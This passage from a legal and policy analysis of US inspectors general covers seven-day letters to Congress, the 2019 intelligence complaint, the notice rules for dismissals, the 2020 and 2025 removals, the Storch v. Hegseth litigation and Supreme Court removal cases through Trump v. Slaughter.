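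The letter produced only part of what Sheehan wanted. Wheeler called on the day of the deadline to try to arrange an interview with Jackson, according to the Washington Examiner's *EPA fights agency watchdog accusations chief of staff stonewalled investigations*. But when Sheehan published a final report on the testimony on December 10, the agency still had not identified the testimony's source. The letter was more effective at informing Congress. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2019) told Wheeler that their committees had first learned of the dispute from the letter, and pressed him to make employees cooperate.

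### Why the letters are rare

One reason is that Congress never defined "particularly serious or flagrant". The law gives no dollar amount or examples. An inspector general will look alarmist if he or she sends a letter about a problem that turns out to be modest, but will probably never have to explain a decision that a serious problem fell just short of the threshold.

A letter also damages the inspector general's relationship with the agency, because it is an accusation made to the committees that control the agency's laws and funding. EPA officials asked Sheehan to withdraw the 2019 letter. When Sheehan refused, Wheeler told lawmakers that the refusal was "troubling" and undermined a "cooperative and iterative relationship". An inspector general who expects to need the agency's help with 30 other audits may decide that one letter is not worth the harm to that relationship.

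The third reason is that threatening to send a letter can be enough. In the 1998 survey, 32 of the 46 inspectors general who gave GAO a view found the seven-day letter useful to a great or very great extent, although none of them had sent one since at least 1990. Three wrote that the threat gets immediate results. Another had twice threatened to send a letter and both times got what the office had asked for.

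These answers are plausible, but they come from the inspectors general who make the threats. GAO's questionnaire was anonymous, so GAO could not ask them what the agencies had been refusing to do or whether the agencies would have complied anyway. At the EPA, a threat with a full draft and a four-day deadline achieved nothing.

Representative Darrell Issa, who chaired the House oversight committee, objected that when an agency gives in to avoid a threatened letter, Congress never hears about the problem. Federal News Network's *Issa seeks closer relationship between IGs, Congress* (2012) describes his argument that inspectors general should give Congress information directly instead of using "the specter of communication with Congress for leverage". A threat can thus serve the agency head, who gets a private chance to fix the problem, at the expense of Congress, the inspector general's other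 principal.

Issa's example was a lavish conference that the General Services Administration held in Las Vegas in October 2010. Government Executive reported that the agency's inspector general had been investigating the spending for almost a year before the story became public in April 2012, and that the agency's leaders knew about the investigation but Congress did not. Issa wrote to 73 inspectors general and asked each to list the seven-day letters sent since January 2009 and any serious problems never reported to Congress.

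The Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2012) replied that it had sent no seven-day letters and knew of no serious problem that Congress had not heard about. It added that its duty to inform Congress covered more than serious or flagrant problems. If other offices also kept Congress informed, the rarity of the letters would be harmless, because Congress would get the same information through reports and briefings.

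The Las Vegas case suggests that not every office did. Silence could be justified if investigators were still checking facts or trying to keep suspects from coordinating their stories. But the agency's leaders knew about the case, and the same reasons would have justified keeping it from them too.

Whether the rarity of seven-day letters is a sign of success therefore depends on what happens after inspectors general threaten to send one, and nobody has counted those threats. Each office could log every threatened letter, the agency's response and the date Congress learned of the problem, then publish the totals in its semiannual report. The letter would be working well as a deterrent if most threats led to quick corrections that Congress heard about within a few months, but Issa would be right if agencies usually complied and Congress usually learned nothing.

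### The 2019 intelligence complaint

A related channel, for intelligence employees who want to report classified wrongdoing to Congress, failed publicly in 2019. These employees can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general of the intelligence community, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees with any comments.

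1. On August 12, 2019, an intelligence officer filed a complaint with the inspector general, Michael Atkinson. It alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the 2020 election.
2. On August 26, the last day of the review period, Atkinson found the complaint credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director.
3. Maguire's seven days ran out on September 2. Maguire had consulted lawyers at the White House and the Justice Department, and did not forward the complaint.
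4. On September 3, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that Maguire had no duty to forward it.
5. On September 9, Atkinson told the two committees that a complaint existed but did not reveal its contents.
6. On September 13, the House committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena for it.
7. On September 25, after press reports about the call, a unanimous Senate resolution and the start of an impeachment inquiry, the administration gave the committees the complaint. It was 23 days late.

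The Justice Department's lawyers based their opinion on the definition of an urgent concern, which at the time covered only intelligence activities within the Director's authority. They reasoned that a President's diplomatic call was not such an activity. Atkinson replied that the Director's responsibilities included protecting elections from foreign interference. The lawyers had a reasonable argument about the wording, but their opinion let the executive branch overrule the inspector general after he had made the credibility decision that the law assigned to him. Almost 70 inspectors general signed a letter from CIGIE asking the department to withdraw or change the opinion. Congress later broadened the definition to cover intelligence activities across the federal government.

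Maguire was in a difficult position because the complaint described a conversation that might be subject to executive privilege, which only the President could waive. The complaint was also about the President, and the channel was weak because it ran through an official he could fire.

Congress found out because Atkinson was willing to reveal that the complaint existed. The New York Times reported that the officer had also outlined the concerns to a House committee aide before filing, so the committee had some warning. Without Atkinson's letter, however, Schiff would have had little basis for a subpoena. The President dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

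The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that a complaint filed in May 2025 against Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had still not reached Congress. The acting inspector general had found the allegation not credible, so the seven-day duty did not apply. An employee whose complaint is found not credible may still go to the intelligence committees, but must first get instructions from the Director on how to do so securely.

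The employee's lawyer accused Gabbard's office of holding up the complaint. Gabbard said she learned only in December that her instructions were needed. Congressional leaders saw a redacted version in early February, and the Senate committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, agreed that the complaint was not credible. He may well have been right, but the employee still needed the accused person's cooperation to reach Congress, which is a poor arrangement even when the accusation is wrong.

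### Designing the route

A clearer threshold would make urgent reports easier to send and harder to avoid. Nextgov's *Issa demands IGs keep reform committee informed* (2012) reports that Issa proposed a very low one, under which anything significant enough to tell an agency head, even informally, should also go to Congress "in due course". Inspectors general would then hesitate to raise early doubts with the agency, and committees would receive a great deal of trivia. A short list of automatic triggers would work better, such as a danger to life, retaliation against a witness, or a senior official's written refusal to give the inspector general requested information. The inspector general could still report other problems at their discretion. Jackson's emails to the EPA's auditors and investigators would have counted as a written refusal, without any argument over what "flagrant" means.

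Seven days is a sensible deadline for most serious problems. It gives the agency time to correct a factual error and write a response, and the inspector general can allow a few more days by sharing a draft, as Sheehan did. If people are in immediate danger, seven days is too long, and the committees should hear the same day.

The route a report takes to Congress matters more than the deadline. Sending it through the agency head respects the head's authority and ensures that Congress sees both sides together. But the inspector general could send the report to the agency head and Congress at the same time, and the head's comments could follow within seven days. Congress would then see the accusation before the agency's answer, which is a disadvantage when the accusation is mistaken, but the agency could no longer stop the report. When a complaint concerns the agency head, or someone with the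 power to dismiss the agency head, the case for bypassing the head is very strong.

If Congress keeps the existing route, it should at least specify what happens when an agency head doesn't forward a report. The IG Act's seven-day provision sets no penalty or fallback for this. Inspectors general can contact Congress themselves, but doing so after the head has refused means openly defying a superior. Congress could require the inspector general to send the report directly on the eighth day unless a committee has confirmed receiving it, which would make direct contact an ordinary duty. For classified reports, Congress would need to set up a secure delivery method in advance, so that neither the inspector general nor an employee has to ask the agency head for instructions.

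## The notice required to remove an inspector general, and the dismissals of 2020 and 2025

Depending on the office, either the President or the agency head can dismiss an inspector general. They usually don't have to show neglect or misconduct, and Congress can't veto the dismissal. The law only requires them to notify Congress of the dismissal, and the reasons for it, 30 days ahead. Congress developed this rule in stages, in 1978, 2008 and 2022. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of most Cabinet departments without following it.

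### Reasons first, then 30 days' warning

The first House draft of the IG Act required the President to give both chambers reasons for any removal. The Justice Department objected that this restricted the President's exclusive power to remove officers he had appointed. The House then dropped the requirement and proposed that the Comptroller General investigate each removal. The Senate restored the requirement, and the House accepted it.

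The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* (2020) traces this history and quotes the Senate committee's report. The committee did not require "cause" for removal, but it expected "some justification" beyond wanting to remove an official whose good work embarrassed the executive. No court could enforce that expectation because it appeared in the report, not the law.

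President Reagan removed every sitting inspector general on January 20, 1981, his first day in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) gives the number as 15, including acting officials, while the complaint that eight dismissed inspectors general filed in 2025 gives it as 16. Members of both parties protested, and the dispute subsided after Reagan renominated five of those he had removed. Representative L. H. Fountain said the worst damage came from the impression that inspectors general were like "political appointees, who expect to be removed with each change in administrations." No incoming President attempted a mass removal again until 2025.

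In 2008 Congress required the President to give it the reasons for removing an inspector general at least 30 days before the removal. The Senate committee wanted time for "an appropriate dialogue" if a dismissal looked political. The House had approved a stronger rule allowing removal only for stated causes, but Congress left it out of the final law. Opponents of that rule argued that an inspector general with so much job security could become isolated from the agency head and the rest of the agency.

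### How forced leave emptied the rule

On June 11, 2009, President Obama notified Congress that he would remove Gerald Walpin, the AmeriCorps inspector general. Walpin's dispute over a settlement had gone to Congress in a seven-day letter the month before. Obama wrote that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Walpin, and put him on leave for the 30-day notice period.

Walpin sued for a writ of mandamus, a court order that compels an official to carry out a clear legal duty. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him, holding that the law created no "clear duty" to explain the removal in more detail. It also reasoned that an inspector general had a right to have the formal removal delayed for 30 days, but not to keep working during that time.

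This left very little of the 2008 rule. A President could send Congress one vague sentence and bar the inspector general from the building the same day. The inspector general kept little except a salary. Congress still had 30 days to object, but someone else had already taken over the investigations, and members had no specific accusation to check.

### The five officials of 2020

President Trump used the same method twice in the spring of 2020. He also replaced two acting inspectors general, whom the notice rule did not cover, and moved to replace a third.

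| Official | Post | Date in 2020 | What the President did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Atkinson | Inspector general of the intelligence community | April 3 | Gave notice of removal |
| Glenn Fine | Acting inspector general, Defense Department | April 7 | Replaced Fine with Sean O'Donnell, the EPA's inspector general |
| Christi Grimm | Acting inspector general, Health and Human Services | May 1 | Announced a nominee for the permanent post; Grimm stayed in the office |
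| Steven Linick | Inspector general, State Department | May 15 | Gave notice of removal |
| Mitch Behm | Acting inspector general, Transportation Department | May 15 | Replaced Behm with Howard Elliott, the department's pipeline safety chief |

Trump told Congress that he no longer had full confidence in Atkinson, and later gave the same reason for removing Linick. He put both on leave during the notice period. Atkinson had told the intelligence committees about the Ukraine complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. The day after sending the notice, Trump told reporters that Atkinson had done a terrible job and had taken a fake report to Congress. The letter to Congress was supposed to explain the removal but did not include this specific reason.

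Linick's office was examining whether Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had used department employees for personal errands. It was also looking into Pompeo's use of an emergency declaration to sell arms to Saudi Arabia and other countries without the usual congressional review. Pompeo said he had recommended the dismissal and denied that it was retaliation. After Atkinson's removal, a bipartisan group of senators had told Trump that citing lost confidence, "without further explanation", did not satisfy the law, but the appeals court's ruling in Walpin's case had suggested that it did.

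The law gave Fine and Behm even less protection. The Vacancies Act generally let the President choose who filled a vacant post temporarily, and it did not expressly limit his power to replace an acting official. Both men were replaced and went back to being deputies. Fellow inspectors general had just chosen Fine to lead the committee overseeing pandemic relief spending, but only a serving inspector general could hold that job, so he lost it along with the acting title. House Democrats said Behm's office was investigating whether Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao had given favorable treatment to Kentucky, the state her husband represented in the Senate.

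Unlike the others, Grimm kept working. In April her office had published a survey in which hospitals reported severe shortages of coronavirus tests and protective equipment, and Trump attacked it publicly. The Senate never confirmed his nominee to replace her. Garvey (2021), in *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*, counts two permanent and two acting officials removed or replaced in 2020, not including Grimm. Her treatment still showed other acting officials that an unwelcome report could put their positions at risk. President Biden later nominated her for the permanent post, which she held from February 2022 until Trump dismissed her in 2025.

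### The rule since 2022

Congress changed the notice requirement in December 2022 to address vague removal letters and forced leave. The President must now give Congress a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for a removal. The notice must also describe any open or completed inquiry into the inspector general.

During the 30 days before a removal, the President may put the inspector general on leave only after finding that the person's presence at work poses a threat. There are four grounds for such a finding:

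- danger to the employee or other people;
- destruction of evidence relevant to an investigation;
- loss of or damage to government property;
- harm to other "legitimate Government interests".

At other times, the President must usually give Congress 15 days' notice before putting an inspector general on leave.

Suppose a President decides on June 1 to dismiss an inspector general. Under the 2008 rule, he could write to Congress that he had lost confidence and put the inspector general on leave the same day. Under the 2022 rule, he must send specific reasons on June 1, and the inspector general normally keeps working until July 1, with time to finish a report, brief the committees and hand over open cases. The fourth ground for leave is broad enough to weaken this protection, although a President who relies on it has to explain why.

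The 2022 law still does not require the President's reasons for removing an inspector general to be good ones. A President could write that he wanted an inspector general who would spend more time on contractors and less on senior officials. That might alarm members of Congress, but it would be a specific reason, and the President could complete the removal 30 days later.

### Bodies with different rules

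Some bodies need more than one person's decision to remove an inspector general. The Congressional Research Service lists these rules in its 2026 primer:

| Where the inspector general works | What a removal requires |
|---|---|
| A smaller body run by a board or commission | Written agreement of two-thirds of the members, and notice to Congress |
| The Postal Service | Written agreement of at least seven of the nine postal governors and three members of the Postal Regulatory Commission, and a cause such as neglect of duty |
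| The Capitol Police | A unanimous vote of the Capitol Police Board's voting members |
| The CIA and the intelligence community | The President's decision, with advance notice to the congressional intelligence committees only |

Requiring several people to agree makes a sudden dismissal harder. On a five-member commission, a chair who wants to dismiss the inspector general needs three other votes, because two-thirds of five rounds up to four. The vote offers much less protection if all the members share the chair's interest in hiding a problem. The Postal Service's rule is the strictest because it also requires cause and involves members of an outside regulator.

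The rules are looser in parts of the legislative branch. At the Library of Congress, for example, the law calls for a written explanation to Congress but does not expressly require it in advance.

### The first use, at the Railroad Retirement Board

President Biden was the first to remove an inspector general under the 2022 rule. On March 29, 2024, he notified Congress that he would dismiss Martin Dickman, who oversaw the Railroad Retirement Board, the agency that pays benefits to railroad workers. CIGIE's Integrity Committee was investigating Dickman at the time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024), the White House said that the committee had found "credible evidence" of abusive treatment of staff and that Dickman had "attempted to impede" the investigation.

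Biden also put Dickman on leave immediately, on the ground that his presence would jeopardize legitimate government interests. So even the first inspector general removed under the new rule did not work during the notice period. But there is a sound reason for an exception, because an accused supervisor who is still at work can pressure witnesses. In this case, Congress could also check the claim against an outside body's investigation.

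Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had introduced the 2022 reforms with colleagues from both parties, objected in a letter to Biden that the White House had sent conclusions without the facts behind them (Grassley, 2024). It had not described the crude remarks Dickman allegedly made, how often he mistreated employees or what he did to obstruct the inquiry. Grassley asked for a new letter so that the White House's first one would not set a poor precedent.

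Grassley's reading fits the words "detailed and case-specific". A full account of each incident could have identified the employees who complained, but the White House could have given dates and numbers without names. In this exchange, the rule worked roughly as Congress intended, since a senator could see the President's reasons, say what was missing and ask for more before the removal took effect.

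On May 1, 2024, Biden notified Congress under the law's rule for acting officials that he would replace Roderick Anderson, the Commerce Department's acting inspector general. The Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House science committee had asked for the change after investigating alleged retaliation against whistleblowers in Anderson's office.

### January 24, 2025

On the evening of Friday, January 24, 2025, four days into Trump's second term, his personnel office emailed dismissals to inspectors general across the government. Each message had two sentences, and the second thanked the recipient for their service. The complaint reproduces the one sent to Phyllis Fong, the Agriculture Department's inspector general since 2002, which said her position was terminated "due to changing priorities", "effective immediately".

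Congress received no notice and no reasons. Mike Ware, the chair of CIGIE and one of those dismissed, replied to the White House that night that the emails were not legally sufficient. Fong went to work on Monday and held several meetings before department employees cut off her computer access, took her phone and deactivated her badge.

Most reports, including Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025), say that Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer says 18. The White House never sent Congress a list, so the early counts came from news outlets and were lower. The primer does not explain its figure, but it refers to removals "early in" the administration, not on one night, so the eighteenth may be the USAID inspector general, whom Trump dismissed in February after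 the warning about spoiling food aid. Or the primer may have counted posts instead of people, because Ware was both inspector general of the Small Business Administration and acting inspector general of the Social Security Administration.

Trump defended the dismissals the next day. He told reporters that he did not know the inspectors general, but that "some people thought that some were unfair" or were not doing their jobs. He called the removals "a very standard thing to do" and compared them to replacing US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district. New Presidents commonly replace US attorneys, but the IG Act requires Presidents to choose inspectors general without regard to party, and no incoming President had removed them as a group since Reagan.

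The White House later called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats who have weaponized the justice system". The records of the eight who sued make that hard to accept as a description of the whole group:

| Inspector general | Agency | In post since | Nominated by | Who followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phyllis Fong | Agriculture | December 2002 | George W. Bush | John Walk, nominated in 2025 |
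| Michael Missal | Veterans Affairs | May 2016 | Obama | Cheryl Mason |
| Mike Ware | Small Business Administration | April 2018 | Trump | Trump named a nominee in spring 2025 |
| Sandra Bruce | Education | December 2021 | Biden | Acting officials; Mark Priebe nominated in 2026 |
| Larry Turner | Labor | December 2021 | Biden | Anthony D'Esposito |
| Christi Grimm | Health and Human Services | February 2022 | Biden | Thomas March Bell, nominated in 2025 |
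| Robert Storch | Defense | December 2022 | Biden | Platte Moring |
| Cardell Richardson | State | May 2024 | Biden | Nominee before the Senate in November 2026 |

Biden nominated five of the eight, but Trump had chosen Storch for an earlier inspector general post at the National Security Agency, and Bruce and Turner had served as acting inspectors general during Trump's first term. Some of the 17 may have deserved dismissal, but the law required the President to say which ones and why.

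By September 2025, Trump had also replaced the acting heads of three inspector general offices, including René Rocque at the Education Department.

Grassley and Senator Dick Durbin, the top Republican and Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump on January 28. They told him that he had not given the notice or the case-specific reasons that the law required, and asked for both "immediately". CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* reported that he had not replied by late September.

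### Storch v. Hegseth

The eight inspectors general sued Trump and the heads of their agencies on February 12, 2025. Their offices together oversaw more than $5 trillion in annual spending. They made three claims:

1. The agency heads broke the IG Act by locking them out, because a removal without notice and reasons had no legal effect.
2. The President and the agency heads acted beyond their legal authority, which lawyers call acting *ultra vires*.
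3. If no other remedy was available, the court should issue a writ of mandamus ordering the government to let them work.

They asked for back pay and for reinstatement until the President removed them lawfully. They did not dispute his power to dismiss them after giving proper notice.

Two days after filing suit, the dismissed inspectors general asked for an emergency order. Judge Ana Reyes criticized them for the request at a ten-minute hearing and threatened penalties if they did not withdraw it, according to press coverage summarized in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS Inspector General*.

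According to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*, the government argued that the law did not require the President to wait 30 days after notifying Congress. That reading is hard to reconcile with the requirement to give notice "not later than 30 days before the removal". It also would not have excused the dismissals, because Trump had not notified Congress at all. The government's more serious argument was that the limits violated the President's constitutional power over executive officers. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, supported the government in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), arguing that the Constitution makes removal at will the "overwhelming default rule".

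Reyes ruled on September 24, 2025, that President Trump had violated the IG Act, writing, "That much is obvious." But she refused to reinstate anyone. A court normally issues an injunction only to prevent irreparable harm, which is harm that money or another later remedy cannot make good. If she put the eight back in office, Trump could send Congress proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm".

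Before the main hearing, Reyes had asked why reinstatement would serve the public if the eight inspectors general might spend the 30-day notice period on leave. The 2022 rule reduces that concern, since Trump could have put them on leave only by finding that each posed a threat.

The ruling reasonably describes what the eight officials lost, but the notice rule mainly protects Congress. During the 30-day notice period, committees could have questioned the inspectors general about open investigations and demanded evidence for the President's reasons. Trump would also have had to explain each dismissal in writing. Congress lost all of that but was not a plaintiff. Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer and 28 other Senate Democrats filed a brief supporting reinstatement, but this did not make their own loss part of the case.

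Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the President's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. That left undecided whether the notice rule was constitutional and whether the eight should receive back pay. She has found that Trump broke the law but has not yet entered a final judgment for the eight.

The case resumed after the Supreme Court ruled in 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the two sides filed a joint report on July 13. A week later, Reyes told them to prepare for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. Both sides had until August 3 to request a conference on their planned motions and until August 10 to respond. The conference was due the week of August 24. The docket, last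 updated on July 22, listed the case as ongoing, with no relief granted.

Reinstatement is now unlikely. Reyes treated the 2025 request as one for a permanent injunction and denied it, so the eight are seeking the remaining remedies, chiefly money. Any award would depend on what the court thinks they lost. If it decides that proper notice would have kept them in office for only 30 more days, each might receive about a month's pay. On a hypothetical salary of $200,000, that is about $16,700 each, or $133,000 for all eight. The government would pay this, not the President, so an award that small would give a future President little reason to wait out the notice period.

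### What notice can achieve

Notice gives Congress time to respond and reasons to examine. It also makes removal politically harder for the President, who has to defend the decision in public while the inspector general is still in office. *Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes tools like this as a way to preserve some independence without forbidding removal, if Congress is "willing to bear the political heat" of using them.

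The record before 2025 offers some support for this view. Between 2008 and 2024, Presidents of both parties gave the required 30 days' notice when they removed confirmed inspectors general, and they gave fuller reasons after Congress demanded more detail. The Congressional Research Service suggested in 2020 that the rule and the Act's other protections had arguably deterred Presidents from treating inspectors general as ordinary political appointees. But removals were also rare before 2008, when the law did not require advance notice. The reaction to Reagan's dismissals had created a custom of leaving inspectors general in place, and that custom may have deterred removals as much as the law did.

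In 2025 Trump ignored both the custom and the law, and the Senate did little to penalize him. That summer it confirmed Cheryl Mason to Michael Missal's old post while Missal was still arguing in court that he legally held it. His lawyers had asked Reyes to rule quickly because a successor might be confirmed. Senators could confirm Mason without endorsing the dismissals, but in doing so they gave up one of their best means of getting an explanation for them.

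Courts cannot easily apply that pressure for them. Lawsuits take many months, while the notice period lasts 30 days, and a judge who expects a lawful second dismissal has little reason to undo the first. It could help if the statute stated clearly that an inspector general stays in office, with full access and pay, until 30 days after Congress receives the reasons. The next President might still refuse to comply, and the courts would have to decide whether Congress can impose such a rule.

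Without a new law or a court ruling, the Senate could decline to consider any successor until the President explains the removal, because appointments to most of these posts need its consent. The drawback is that the post would stay vacant in the meantime, and an acting official might suit the President. The tactic would also be credible only if the Senate applied it to Presidents of both parties. But a committee chair could begin it alone by refusing to schedule a nominee's hearing until the President sends the missing letter.

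## How far the law allows an overseer to be protected from dismissal

Congress could try to give inspectors general stronger protection than a notice rule by allowing dismissal only for specified reasons, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. Lawyers call this for-cause protection. Whether the courts would accept it depends on Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single President. If all executive power belongs to the President, officials who carry out the law are using his power, and he has a claim to dismiss anyone he no longer trusts with it. But Congress creates the offices those officials hold, and the Constitution mentions no way of removing them except impeachment.

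An official's rank strongly affects how far the law allows protection from dismissal. Principal officers, such as Cabinet secretaries, answer directly to the President, who needs the Senate's consent to appoint them. Inferior officers also have significant legal authority, but they work under a superior who can direct them. Congress may let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers without a Senate vote. Most government workers are neither, and lawyers call them employees. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* points out that an official's title and place on the organization chart do not settle which category the official belongs to.

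### The cases before 2026

In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court sided with a naval cadet engineer whom the Navy had tried to dismiss to save money. By law, the Navy first had to show that he had failed an examination or that a court-martial had found misconduct. The Court reasoned that when Congress lets a department head appoint inferior officers, it may also restrict how the head removes them. The Court left open whether Congress could also restrict the removal of principal officers.

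In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down the part of an 1876 law that required the President to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster. Woodrow Wilson had dismissed the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without that consent. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, wrote that a President cannot carry out the laws alone and so must be able to remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible". Taft accepted that *Perkins* was still good law.

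Nine years later the Court unanimously limited *Myers*. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without citing any of the causes for dismissal the law listed. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court held that Congress could require cause because the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", not executive. That work included investigating and reporting for Congress, which inspectors general also do.

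*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned the independent counsel, a temporary prosecutor Congress had created to investigate crimes by senior executive branch officials. A panel of judges appointed the counsel, and the Attorney General could dismiss the counsel only for good cause. The Court upheld this arrangement by seven votes to one. It asked whether the restriction on dismissal prevented the President from doing his constitutional job, and no longer relied on the "quasi" labels.

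The Court then turned back toward *Myers*. In 2010 it rejected an arrangement in which officials removable only for cause worked under commissioners with the same protection. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it struck down for-cause protection for the bureau's director because Congress had put one person in charge of an agency with broad powers. The Court recognized only two exceptions to the President's power of removal, one for expert commissions with several members and one for inferior officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority".

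### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court ended the exception for expert commissions on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Court held 6–3 that he could dismiss them, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC does executive work when it makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues in federal court. He argued that the President must therefore be able to dismiss the people who do this work, so that voters know whom to blame. Roberts also doubted that "independent" agencies are independent of politics, because officials whom Congress protects from the President often become more obedient to Congress. That objection is somewhat persuasive when the law requires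 an official to report to Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Her best historical argument concerns the First Congress's 1789 debate on removing department heads, which was central to the majority's case. She argued that the House was deciding whether the President needed the Senate's agreement to dismiss an officer, not whether Congress could limit the grounds for dismissal. Roberts answered that the two questions are the same, because Congress cannot limit a power that comes from the Constitution. But a member of the House could easily have rejected a Senate veto and still accepted a rule against arbitrary dismissal. Sotomayor also pointed out that Congress had been creating commissions with for-cause protection since 1887, with the agreement of more than a dozen Presidents.

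She repeated the 1935 Court's observation that someone who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". This is the practical reason for protecting any overseer from dismissal. The majority did not really dispute it, but held that the Constitution puts the President's responsibility for his subordinates first.

Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority's logic offers little reason to stop at principal officers, since inferior officers use executive power too. Government lawyers could now quote that argument against the officials it was meant to help. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad". But Roberts did not decide whether the same reasoning applies to inferior officers, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, described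 the holding as one about principal officers.

### Trump v. Cook

On the same day, the Court decided five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Congress may protect governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from dismissal. Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Roberts reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept free of presidential control. He also held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer it before she could be dismissed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, saw "serious tension" between the decision and *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

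The decision suggests that an office with a founding-era predecessor has a better chance of protection from dismissal. For an auditor, the nearest predecessor is probably the Comptroller of the Treasury, which the First Congress created to settle the government's accounts. James Madison told that Congress there might be "strong reasons" why such an officer should not serve at the President's pleasure. But he proposed a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President", as Roberts noted in *Slaughter*. Thomas Jefferson, as President, said he had no right to interfere with the Comptroller's work. This history gives more support for protecting an auditor's judgments from interference than for protecting the auditor from dismissal.

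*Cook* would not help most inspectors general in other ways either. The right to a hearing came from having both a fixed term and for-cause protection, and only two inspectors general have fixed terms. The Court did confirm that judges can keep an official in office during a lawsuit, but Judge Ana Reyes refused to reinstate the inspectors general dismissed in 2025 for a different reason, the lack of irreparable harm.

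### Where inspectors general fit

No Justice mentioned inspectors general in *Slaughter*, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether they are principal or inferior officers. There is a good case that they are inferior officers. They work under an agency head's general supervision, and they cannot order anyone to change a program because their recommendations are not binding. Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor at Stanford, told E&E News in *White House cites Supreme Court case to justify science purge* (2026) that "officials with binding authority are typically principal officers".

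The government could answer that this supervision is limited. An agency head usually cannot stop an investigation or edit a report, and only the President can dismiss an establishment inspector general. Senate confirmation also makes the post look like a principal office, although Congress may require it for inferior officers too. The argument for inferior rank still seems stronger, because the agency head still decides what the agency does. But the more independent an inspector general is from the agency head, the more the post looks like a principal office, and Congress can no longer protect principal officers from dismissal if they use executive power.

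The next dispute would be whether inspectors general use executive power at all. In their favor, Roberts acknowledged that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may merely help Congress legislate. Audits and semiannual reports fit that description well. Inspectors general also cannot issue regulations or impose penalties of the kind that made the FTC an easy case.

But Roberts elsewhere called investigative power "quintessentially executive" and listed the FTC's investigations of businesses among its powers. Inspectors general can issue subpoenas, and some of their staff have police powers. Roberts also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it, but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". An inspector general works inside a department that the President runs. A court would therefore probably find that the office holds at least some executive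 power, and almost certainly would if the office had police powers. An office that only audited would have a better argument, but it would lose the powers that make witnesses and suspects take an inspector general seriously.

If inspectors general are inferior officers who use executive power, they can be protected from dismissal only under the remaining exception in *Seila Law*. They mostly fit it, because Congress barred them from running programs and so left them little policymaking authority, though they do administer their own offices and staff. Their appointment is a harder problem. A department head appointed the officer in *Perkins*, and a panel of judges appointed the one in *Morrison*. But the postmaster in *Myers* was appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, as establishment inspectors general are, and he lost his case. Lawyers for an inspector general would reply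 that the law in *Myers* gave senators a veto over the dismissal, which for-cause protection would not.

### Does the notice rule restrict removal?

The 30-day notice rule for inspectors general is much milder than for-cause protection. The President can remove an inspector general for any reason and without anyone's permission, but must tell Congress why 30 days beforehand. Defenders can fairly call this a reporting duty, which gives Congress the facts it needs to decide whether to hold hearings or change the law.

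The case against the rule starts with the fact that, during that month, an inspector general the President has decided to dismiss still holds office and can issue subpoenas, and the President usually cannot put that person on leave. Roberts wrote that Congress may not "saddle" the President "with those with whom he cannot work", and he made no exception for short periods. In 1977, long before Congress added any waiting period, the Justice Department objected even to a duty to explain removals.

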